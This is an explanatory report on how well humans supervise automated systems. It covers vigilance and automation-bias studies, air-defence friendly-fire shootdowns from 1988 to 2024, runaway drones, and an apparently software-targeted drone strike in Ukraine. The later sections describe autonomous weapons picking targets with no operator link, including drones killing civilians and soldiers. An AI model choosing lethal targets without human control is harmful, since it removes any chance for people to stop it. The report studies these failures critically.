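In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, according to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Mackworth had people watch a simulated radar display for rare signals. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* reports that their detection rate fell markedly within the first half-hour.

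*Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) reports that psychologists have reproduced this decline many times but still disagree about its cause. Some blame falling alertness, while others think watching uses up limited mental resources. Giving watchers more to do might help if they are drowsy, but would make the decline worse if their mental resources are exhausted. Shorter shifts ought to help in either case.

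Automation tends to make monitoring more monotonous. It turns operators into passive supervisors of machines that very rarely fail, and they may struggle to understand a failure when it happens, according to *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes the same pattern in people supervising self-driving vehicles, who disengage during long routine stretches and then face a hazard that needs their full immediate attention.

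Monotony is a problem for a soldier watching an air-defence battery in automatic mode. For a school reviewer who gets a dozen alerts a day, the alerts break up the monotony, but nearly all of them are harmless, so the reviewer can easily start expecting the next one to be harmless too.

### Loss of skill

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the loss of skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper that drew mainly on industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the machine fails. But operators who no longer do the job by hand get out of practice, and an emergency demands more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge pointed out that the first supervisors of automated plants had learned the work by hand, and that their successors would not have. She also argued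 that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which routine performance improves as automation increases, but people get significantly worse at noticing failures and reacting to them.

People can also learn to make the same mistakes as a machine. In one experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants who had worked with a biased AI kept making its characteristic error when they later worked without it. They also extended the error to ambiguous cases.

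Loss of skill is probably a bigger problem for someone who must suddenly fly a drone or track aircraft by hand than for someone who judges flagged images every day. The image reviewer gets plenty of practice, but practice teaches little without feedback, and a reviewer who sees only flagged images never learns what the software missed.

### Too little time

Even an alert and skilled supervisor can run out of time. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a sensor picks up a drone 1 km away, flying straight towards a crowd at 20 metres per second. It will arrive in 50 seconds. If classifying the drone, relaying the alert and firing take 30 seconds in total, the operator has 20 seconds to judge whether it is a threat. If five drones arrive together, the operator has 4 seconds for each, assuming that the equipment can deal with all five at once. In general:

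Time to judge each drone = (distance ÷ speed − time for the other steps) ÷ number of drones

Small changes can make a large difference:

| Change to the single-drone example | Time left to judge |
| --- | --- |
| None | 20 seconds |
| The sensor detects the drone at 2 km | 70 seconds |
| The other steps take 15 seconds | 35 seconds |
| The drone flies at 40 metres per second | None, since it arrives 5 seconds before the system could fire |

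Faster software can give a supervisor more time to think, as long as the organisation does not use the time saved to fire sooner or to give each operator more targets.

If the operator cannot decide in time, the system follows its default. A system with a human in the loop holds fire, so a dangerous drone may get through, while a system with a human on the loop fires, even at a harmless drone such as one belonging to a television crew.

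A heavy caseload, like a fast drone, can leave human supervisors too little time to catch errors. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, told the Financial Times that human overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule, as Hindi (2025) reported in *Green*.

### What reviewers do catch

Reviewers catch many errors when they have time and do not know what the machine concluded. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces, most of them different people whom one of four commercial face recognition systems had scored as similar enough to match. The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches the systems made on a lower security setting and 21% of those made on the strictest setting tested.

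A stricter setting produces fewer false matches, but those that remain are between people who look more alike. It is still safer overall. The strictest setting produced roughly a hundredth as many false matches as the lower one, and the volunteers were about two and a half times as likely to accept each of them, so about one-fortieth as many would get past both the software and the reviewer. A police force that tightens its software should still expect its reviewers to catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

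The volunteers also failed to recognise a third of the genuine matches. The photographs were of passport quality, and police images are often worse. Unlike the volunteers, real reviewers usually know the system's result, and automation bias could make them more likely to accept a false match.

Luggage screening shows a similar trade-off between false alarms and misses. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* compares the decisions of inspectors and a contraband detection model on 33,819 images. An expert took a second look to settle who was right. The model wrongly flagged 4,952 images, and the inspectors correctly cleared 90% of them. But they also cleared 840 images that the model had rightly flagged. If the inspectors had reviewed only the flagged images and made the final decision, missed items would have risen from 339 to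 1,179, out of 8,627.

Reviewers may not know when they are doing badly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI that wrote software. They ran tests and inspected the results, but not in ways that would have exposed the hidden defects. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more of the defects on some than on others. Checking code is very different from checking a gun alert, but if the same holds for gun alerts, asking reviewers whether they are sure is a poor safeguard.

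### Whether training helps

Training people about automation bias seems to reduce errors of commission but not eliminate them. In Skitka's experiment with 144 students, those who learned about the bias beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. They missed just as many events that the automation failed to announce. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no clear effect, and neither did adding the word "verify" to the display.

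The best evidence from a military group is more encouraging. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated civilians from the nine-country experiment. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and the civilians 18%. The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing, while testing made little difference to the civilians.

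Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot prove it. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77% of practice aircraft correctly against the civilians' 52%. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but people who choose a military career may differ from civilians in other ways. Although the cadets were better at resisting bad advice, they were no better at taking good advice, since both groups stuck to a wrong answer despite correct advice in about 45% of trials. The test also did not measure errors of omission, which training had failed to reduce in Skitka's experiment.

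### Stanislav Petrov

The most famous example of a person overruling a machine is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On the night of 26 September 1983, Petrov was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when the satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected off clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

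Petrov's decision shows that a person can reject a machine's warning under extreme pressure, but not that people usually will. Even if only one officer in 20 would have done the same, there was a 5% chance that one of them would be on duty. An officer who dismissed every warning without thinking would also have been right that night. Since the United States never launched an attack, nobody knows whether Petrov would have recognised a real one.

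Petrov was able to question the warning because he knew the system's weaknesses and had a clear idea of what a real attack would look like. He could also compare the warning with a separate sensor, and he had a few minutes to think. Few people who receive a gun alert on their phone have all of these advantages. A separate source of information is not enough by itself, since Skitka's students had perfectly reliable gauges and mostly followed the wrong instructions anyway.

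### Whether oversight rules can make things worse

Many governments respond to the risk of machine error by requiring a person to oversee the machine. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 40 such policies and argued that they can do harm. In his view, people are unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt an unreliable tool because a person will check its output, and both the agency and the vendor can then avoid responsibility for the harm it does.

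Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency is allowed to go ahead.

Kenwood only partly fits this argument. Omnilert defended a high rate of false alerts by saying that people would check them. But the safety staff who checked this alert judged it correctly, and the failure came afterwards.

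One reply is that oversight can be worthwhile even if it misses some errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework by researchers from several disciplines, describes it as one layer of safety in a larger risk-management system, and one that cannot deal with every risk. Edakoth and colleagues' results support this, because a check that stops four out of five false matches could prevent many wrongful arrests. But the check could also do net harm if it leads a police force to use software it would otherwise have rejected.

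Another reply is that overseers can be useful without making the system more accurate. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that people do not improve the accuracy of AI systems, and discusses other goals they could realistically achieve. For example, an overseer might listen to the explanation of a person the system flagged.

Neither reply meets Green's central demand for evidence that a particular check works. Human review is most doubtful when the reviewer has only the blurred picture the software analyzed, already knows the software's result and has a queue of other cases, and more promising when the reviewer has separate information and enough time to use it. A school district could test its reviewers by mixing staged pictures of guns and harmless objects into their daily alerts and counting the mistakes, with safeguards to keep the staged alerts from reaching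 the police. Airports already test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags.

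## Air-defence systems that shot down the wrong aircraft

Laboratory studies show that people defer to machines, but they provide less evidence about trained crews with live weapons. Four shootdowns by US forces between 1988 and 2024 provide some. One cruiser destroyed an Iranian airliner, Patriot missile batteries destroyed a British jet and an American one, and another cruiser destroyed an American jet. The captain decided to fire in both naval cases, but in one of the Patriot cases nobody meant to fire.

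### How a radar track becomes a target

A radar sends out radio pulses and picks up the echoes. A computer joins successive echoes into a track, a numbered record of one object's position, course, speed and altitude. Ships, aircraft and missile batteries exchange tracks over radio data links, so they must all use the same number for the same object.

The crew then needs to know who the detected object belongs to. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment queries an aircraft by radio, and a coded reply marks it as friendly. Replies come in several modes, including Mode II, which is military; Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use; and Mode IV, which is military and encrypted. IFF can confirm that an aircraft is friendly, but not that it is hostile. An aircraft that gives no friendly reply may be an enemy, or it may be an airliner or a friendly jet with faulty equipment.

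Next, the software or the crew classifies the track by comparing its behaviour with that of known threats. The rules of engagement, a unit's orders on when it may fire, treat each class differently, so a mistake in classification can change whose permission the crew needs before firing.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the two engagement modes of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator approves (human in the loop), while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (human on the loop). In both modes, the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

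### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Aegis tracked the airliner correctly throughout. The ship's recordings show the airliner climbing steadily inside its assigned airway and sending the right civilian code.

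The crew's first mistake involved identification friend or foe (IFF) signals. An operator saw a brief Mode II reply with a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner had no Mode II equipment. The reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had aimed the query at the airport and the equipment did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day also carried radio signals unusually far. The operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague added that label to the track on the ship's large display.

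The second mistake concerned altitude. In the last half-minute or so before the captain, William Rogers, decided to fire, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending, as it might in an attack. It was climbing through about 12,000 feet. The large displays could not show altitude, so anyone checking it had to read a smaller screen. The captain's adviser on air threats had one directly in front of him but did not look at it. He later said of the operators, "I had no reason to doubt them."

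Two explanations for the false reports of descent remain possible. Navy medical officers who assisted the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress reject information that doesn't fit what they expect. The other explanation is a mix-up of track numbers. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474, but the computers then switched to another ship's number for it, 4131. Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, says in *The Fog of War* that Rogers asked about 4474 after the computer had reassigned that number to a US Navy jet descending at 450 knots.

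The inquiry's timeline gives some support to the idea that the crew read another aircraft's speed because the computer had reused a track number. One operator briefly selected track 4474 and got an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. The airliner never exceeded about 385 knots before the missiles hit, yet the ship afterwards reported the airliner's speed as 445. *The Vicennes incident*, a study of the mix-up, treats it as one possible explanation. Stress and the reused number could both have contributed, but they call for different remedies. Better training might help with stress, while the computer should not give an old number to a new aircraft during an engagement.

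One officer on the Vincennes stood up and said that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, correctly concluded that it was an airliner. According to Cox, he kept this to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had a better picture. A sailor checked the flight schedule but found no match, partly because the flight was 27 minutes late and the ship and the airport used different time zones.

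The ship repeatedly warned the aircraft on military and international distress frequencies, but never on the air traffic control frequencies the pilot was using. The pilot's silence probably seemed more suspicious than it was. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the area had issued 150 such challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial aircraft. A crew could easily conclude from this that aircraft worth challenging were usually military. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single control centre in the region in one week that July.

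Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably had not determined the decision, given the gunfight, the unanswered warnings and the lack of time. General George Crist, who led US forces in the region, thought it "may have been pivotal" and censured the air-threat adviser. The Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn. The inquiry blamed no one on the US side and found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he was given.

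It also found that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. This is nearly the reverse of automation bias, since the crew trusted one another over an accurate machine. Replacing the crew with software might still not have saved the airliner. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, so the software would have needed its own rule for deciding which aircraft were hostile.

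Rogers controlled the weapon. He had planned to fire when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, but chose to wait. By Crist's estimate, he had less than a minute to make the final decision, and he relied on reports he had no time to check. He had also helped to create that pressure. Cox writes that Rogers took the ship into Iranian waters, contrary to standing orders, to pursue the gunboats that had fired a short burst near his helicopter.

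### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There, almost anything that looked like a missile was one, and a wrong shot mattered little compared with a nuclear strike. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly. Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s, calls its software "brittle", meaning it handles unusual or ambiguous situations badly. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told units not to use automatic mode. It changed this policy after using the mode against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

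During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were used to defend against ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, they engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and at least eight of those engagements succeeded. Over the same 30-day period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements, two of which brought down friendly aircraft, killing three crew members in total.

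Even a very reliable system would have had difficulty avoiding mistakes at this scale. About 60 batteries and 41,000 flights made nearly 2.5 million possible pairings of a battery with a friendly flight. If every battery could detect every flight, and the chance of a battery mistaking a given flight for a missile was one in a million, the coalition should have expected two or three such mistakes. In reality, each battery detected only some of the flights, but it checked each of those many times.

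Patriot batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. One battery's software misidentified a British Tornado jet as one of these missiles, so the self-defence rule allowed the battery to fire. The Board's full report is classified, and its public summary does not specify which features of the Tornado's flight matched the software's description of a missile.

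The identification friend or foe (IFF) system should have caught the error, but the Defense Science Board found that its Mode IV "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises before the war. Data links between air-defence units were also weak, which could leave a battery "very much alone" on the battlefield. The crew were the remaining safeguard, but the Army had trained them to trust the software.

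**The F/A-18.** After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted every target checked again before Patriot fired, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it.

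The safety measure failed because it moved the human decision to a different switch without changing what the software would do next. Bringing a launcher to ready is normally a precaution, but here it also removed the last barrier to firing. The shot was an uncommanded action because no one ordered it, although an officer's order had triggered it. The crew could in principle have aborted the interceptor, but Hawley doubts they were certain that they had engaged the F/A-18.

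Commanders could have switched to semi-automatic mode instead, but ballistic missiles arrive too fast for operators to direct each step of an engagement. Patriot lacked an option between the two, and automatic mode gave operators few points at which to influence the software's decisions. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This largely took them out of the war, since a ballistic missile could land before permission came. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that needed intercepting.

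An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, because there had been enough evidence to abort the shot. Hawley thought this was unfair and an example of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that tests before the 2003 Iraq war had shown the Patriot software misclassifying tracks. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and operator training did not include warnings about it. The Army also placed inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley had a stake in the argument, having warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, but others reached similar conclusions. An Army board criticised training built on "rote drills", and the Defense Science Board called for more operator control.

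The Army has since taught crews to question Patriot's classifications. But as of 2017 it had not made their training much longer, and crews still made similar mistakes in tests when events did not follow the script. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second passed within about 100 feet of the other jet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The mistake had some basis. A US official told TWZ that the carrier's strike group had shot down two real cruise missiles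 and two attack drones around that time (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*).

The Navy published a redacted version of its investigation in December 2025. Two systems that should have marked the jets as friendly had been failing for weeks. Identification friend or foe (IFF) sometimes showed out-of-date replies or failed to match replies to tracks. The other system was Link 16, the network over which friendly ships and aircraft share their positions. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), it went down for about three hours that evening but came back more than two hours before the shootdown, so the outage cannot be the whole explanation.

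TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew on duty did not know that IFF was not working. This made the fault much more dangerous, because a crew that thinks its IFF is working may treat a missing reply as evidence of an enemy rather than discount it.

Several other things went wrong at about the same time. The shift was changing in the ship's combat information center, the room from which the crew runs a battle. A helicopter landing had forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage, and the radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead was faulty. The software listed the two jets as "unknown", and because the crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, an unknown object coming towards them looked like a missile.

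The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the whole strike group, but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The ship's crew took no part in planning that night's air strikes on Yemen, and many of them did not know when the jets would leave or return. The article also says no mechanical failure contributed, which seems to conflict with the IFF malfunction it describes.

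At 11:25 pm GMT, as the missiles were flying, someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes, Marine Corps Times reports. A faster order might not have saved either jet, since the ship fired both missiles within about a minute. But the crew had also targeted a third jet, which escaped only because the ship did not fire again.

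Investigators put most of the blame on the captain. They found that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", but that "action at multiple levels" could have prevented it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they also faulted crew members for relying too heavily on the ship's technology and failing to voice concerns. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess the combined risk of bad equipment and an unpractised strike group.

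The Navy had judged Captain Rogers far more kindly in 1988, in large part because it applied a different test. Investigators in the Vincennes case considered whether his decision was prudent given what his crew had told him. Those in the Gettysburg case considered everything available to the captain, including his ability to find out about the faulty equipment and allow for it. Rogers might well have failed that test, since his ship's computers showed the airliner climbing. The newer standard is better for anyone supervising an automated system because it makes them responsible for knowing when the system isn't working, though it is fair only if someone tells them about the faults.

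The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis software. The IFF problem also affected other ships, so retraining one crew would not have fixed it.

### Separating the causes

| Case | Machine fault | Design choice | Crew error | Command failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vincennes, 1988 | None that mattered | No altitude on the large displays; IFF query did not follow the aircraft | Reported a descent that was not happening; adviser did not check | Captain entered Iranian waters; fleet first sent ships airline schedules five days earlier |
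| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Wrong classification; unreliable IFF | Mostly automatic operation among thousands of friendly flights | Accepted the classification | Army knew of misclassification but did not train crews for it |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | False track from radar interference | Readying a launcher allowed automatic fire | Ordered launchers to ready without allowing for the mode | Relied on standby while leaving automatic mode on |
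| Gettysburg, 2024 | IFF and Link 16 faults | IFF software that worked badly with other systems | Took returning jets for missiles; slow to order a cease-fire | Sent an unpractised ship into combat with known faults |

Some of these entries are debatable. For example, the officer who readied the launchers made an error, but the system's design made that error easy to make and left little time to correct it. The sensors on the Vincennes worked, so fixing every faulty sensor would not be enough to prevent such shootdowns.

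In each case, a tentative identification came to be treated as fact as it passed from one person or machine to the next. A momentary IFF reply led to an aircraft being labelled an F-14, and an unknown track was treated as a cruise missile. A display could help by showing where a label came from, how old it is and what evidence contradicts it. The Vincennes crew would then have seen that the "F-14" label came from a single Mode II reply several minutes old, and that the aircraft's steady climb contradicted it.

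### What carries over to airports

Counter-drone crews near a civilian airport face the same main problem as the Patriot crews, which is that nearly everything in the sky is harmless. Small drones do not usually carry military IFF, so a missing reply is even weaker evidence of a threat from a drone than from a jet. The aircraft most likely to be shot down by mistake is probably another agency's drone, as in the Texas laser incident of February 2026.

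Marking safe routes on the operators' screens would help, but only if the markings are accurate. Flight 655's airway was 20 nautical miles wide, but one of the Vincennes' displays showed it as a single line. Rogers thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles off the centre, although it was well inside the airway.

A false alarm can also endanger an airliner without anyone firing. In June 1988, a month before the Vincennes shootdown, the US warship Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and nearly collided with another civilian aircraft, according to the Department of Defense inquiry. Counter-drone crews should therefore let air traffic control instruct pilots, and should warn controllers before using a jammer or laser that could affect nearby aircraft.

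Other parts of the comparison are weaker. The radar operators on the Vincennes could not tell a large aircraft from a small one, but an airport crew with a camera often can, at least in clear weather. An airliner on approach is also in contact with the control tower. The airport crew is therefore much less likely to mistake an airliner for a small drone than the Vincennes crew was to mistake one for a fighter. Drones are also slower than jets, but radar may not detect a small one until it is close.

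The biggest difference is the danger of waiting. Rogers believed he might lose his ship if he held fire. An airport can usually stop take-offs and send arriving aircraft elsewhere while someone identifies the drone. That is expensive, and it doesn't help if the drone is flying towards a crowded terminal or an aircraft that is about to land. But in the ordinary case of one unexplained drone, being able to stop flights removes most of the argument for automatic fire. That argument is stronger when many drones attack at once, because they could overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot.

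## Weapons and drones that act after human command has ended

Sometimes a machine keeps acting after people have stopped directing it, so nobody has the choice to hold fire that the captains of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg had. A broken part can make a weapon swing or fire. A drone can lose its radio link and then respond badly. An armed force can also deliberately send out a weapon that picks its target when no operator is in contact with it.

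### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatla, an army training centre in the Northern Cape. Early reports described the computerised gun as out of control. Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007) wrote in *9 killed in army horror* that it sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty.

*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), the defence minister's statement to parliament, describes a much shorter burst. According to the statement, eight twin-barrelled 35 mm guns stood 20 metres apart, all facing the same way. The soldiers were using manual mode, in which the crew aims the gun and clamps it in position, rather than electric mode, in which the barrels can move within safety limits set by a computer. The gun at the right-hand end had a stoppage, and technicians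 repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, it swung fully to the left, towards the other guns, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second.

On this account, the crew meant to fire, but nobody commanded the gun to swing. The gun did not select a target, so it was not acting as an autonomous weapon.

A military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, as Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota*. A connection had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun sideways and the lever that selects hand or motor drive. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Two days before the accident, another battery had fired at least 500 rounds from each of eight guns without trouble, so a successful firing exercise did not rule out this fault.

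Engelbrecht (2008) reports in *Software acquitted* that the board and the police both ruled out software and negligence. Richard Young, the head of a defence electronics company, disagreed about negligence. He said the gun apparently lacked its end-stops, which would have kept it from turning too far and cut its electrical and hydraulic power. Soon after the accident, he had told ITWeb that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials in the 1990s. His company had worked on upgrades to the army's air-defence guns, so he knew the equipment but was not a neutral witness.

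These explanations are compatible, since a broken connection could have started the swing and missing end-stops could have let it continue. Opposition politician Pieter Groenewald also asked why the gun's static safety pins had not limited its field of fire, according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report*. Such questions were hard to settle because the government had announced the board's conclusion without releasing the full report.

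The number of shots is uncertain. Engelbrecht reports that the gun fired eight shells in two seconds, but a barrel of this type normally fires about nine rounds a second. At that rate, eight shots would take about one second and 15 to 20 would take about two. Nobody had time to intervene in either case.

### What a drone does when it loses its link

A drone that loses its link, the radio connection to its operator, follows a response that someone chose in advance. There are four common ones:

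| Response | Reason for choosing it | How it can fail over a populated area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hover | The link may come back within seconds | The drone blocks the path of a helicopter, or runs its battery down above people |
| Return to the launch point | The operator can recover the drone | It hits a crane or tower on the way, or returns to where a police car used to be |
| Land | The flight ends quickly | It comes down on a road or a crowd |
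| Continue as planned | The drone can finish its task, and its route stays predictable | The plan is out of date, and nobody can cancel it |

No single response is safe everywhere when a drone loses human command. Landing at once is sensible over an empty field but dangerous over a motorway. Operators can reduce the risk by choosing a response for each flight, but they cannot foresee everything that will happen below the drone.

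Interference that blocks the operator's signal can also block satellite navigation. A drone that relies on satellites to determine its position may then be unable to hold still or find its way back.

Emergencies add to the danger because more aircraft are flying in the same area. In July 2025, a state police drone and a National Guard helicopter collided during the response to floods in Kerrville, Texas. The helicopter landed with almost no damage. The police drone had permission to be there, although city officials at first blamed an illegal private drone. There is no sign that the police drone had lost its link to its operator. A collision would be even harder to avoid if the operator could no longer steer the drone.

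### Two runaway drones

On 16 August 1956, the US Navy launched an old Hellcat fighter, converted to fly by radio control, from Point Mugu on the Californian coast. The drone stopped responding to commands and turned towards Los Angeles, according to The X-Hunters' *The Battle of Palmdale*.

The Air Force sent jet fighters after the drone. They fired 208 rockets in three passes and missed every time, Cougar News reports. The drone eventually ran out of fuel and came down about eight miles east of Palmdale, snagging power lines as it fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Battle of Palmdale’*.

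The rockets did far more damage than the drone. Military.com's *The Battle of Palmdale* describes shrapnel flying into homes and a rocket coming through a living-room window. Other rockets set oil fields alight and nearly blew up a factory that made explosives and rocket fuel. The fires burned more than 1,000 acres, but nobody died.

Leaving the drone alone would have done less harm, though nobody could have known that at the time. The drone was a fighter plane, and it might have killed many people if it had crashed in Los Angeles. But the pilots first fired over mountains, where a crash was unlikely to hurt anyone, and every rocket that missed would hit the ground. Anyone deciding whether to shoot down a runaway drone should weigh the danger of letting it fly on against the danger from missed shots.

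In August 2010, a Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost contact with its operators during a test flight from southern Maryland. Its software should have returned it to base, but it flew about 23 miles towards Washington and entered the restricted airspace around the capital. Operators regained control after about half an hour and landed it safely. The Navy blamed a software fault.

The Fire Scout had a suitable fallback, but it did not work. Such faults can easily go unnoticed because the fallback runs only when the link fails, so ordinary flights do not test it. Operators need to cut the link deliberately somewhere safe to find out whether the drone comes back.

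### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

At Lohatla and in both runaway flights, people lost control they had meant to keep. An autonomous weapon with no link to an operator is designed to work without that control. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in southeastern Ukraine. They were a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48.

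Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators told The New York Times that people had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software was meant to pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). The drone never reached the tanks because it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

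The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which emitted radio signals, and drones of this kind had no antenna for communicating with an operator. This is good evidence that nobody was steering them, but they could have been following a preset route. Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian version of the New York Times report, raises this possibility but says that a drone following a preset route would not need the Nvidia minicomputer that investigators found.

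The minicomputer held terrain images that helped the drone stay on course, so a drone could need it for navigation alone. The best evidence that it was also meant for targeting is its code. The minicomputer was not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they could read which types of object its developers had trained it to recognise and attack.

Nearly all of these findings come from one side in a war. Reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the New York Times article. The description of the code relies on statements by Ukrainian officials.

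The drone was therefore very likely flying without an operator, and its software was likely meant to choose the final target. Nobody has shown that the software had chosen one before the drone hit the wall. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at a Washington think tank, told The New York Times that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

The software probably did not select the people the drone killed. The drone crashed, as a piloted drone might have, but a pilot who saw people below could have tried to steer away. Nobody could redirect this drone after launch. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". They also selected the petrol station, so people had made much of the targeting decision before launch.

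### Earlier reports from Ukraine and Libya

Autonomous drones may have killed soldiers in 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist about a test that year in which drones attacked everything they found in a chosen area. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that the test involved ten drones near the city of Bakhmut and that at least two soldiers died. There was no video feed or other link to the drones, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

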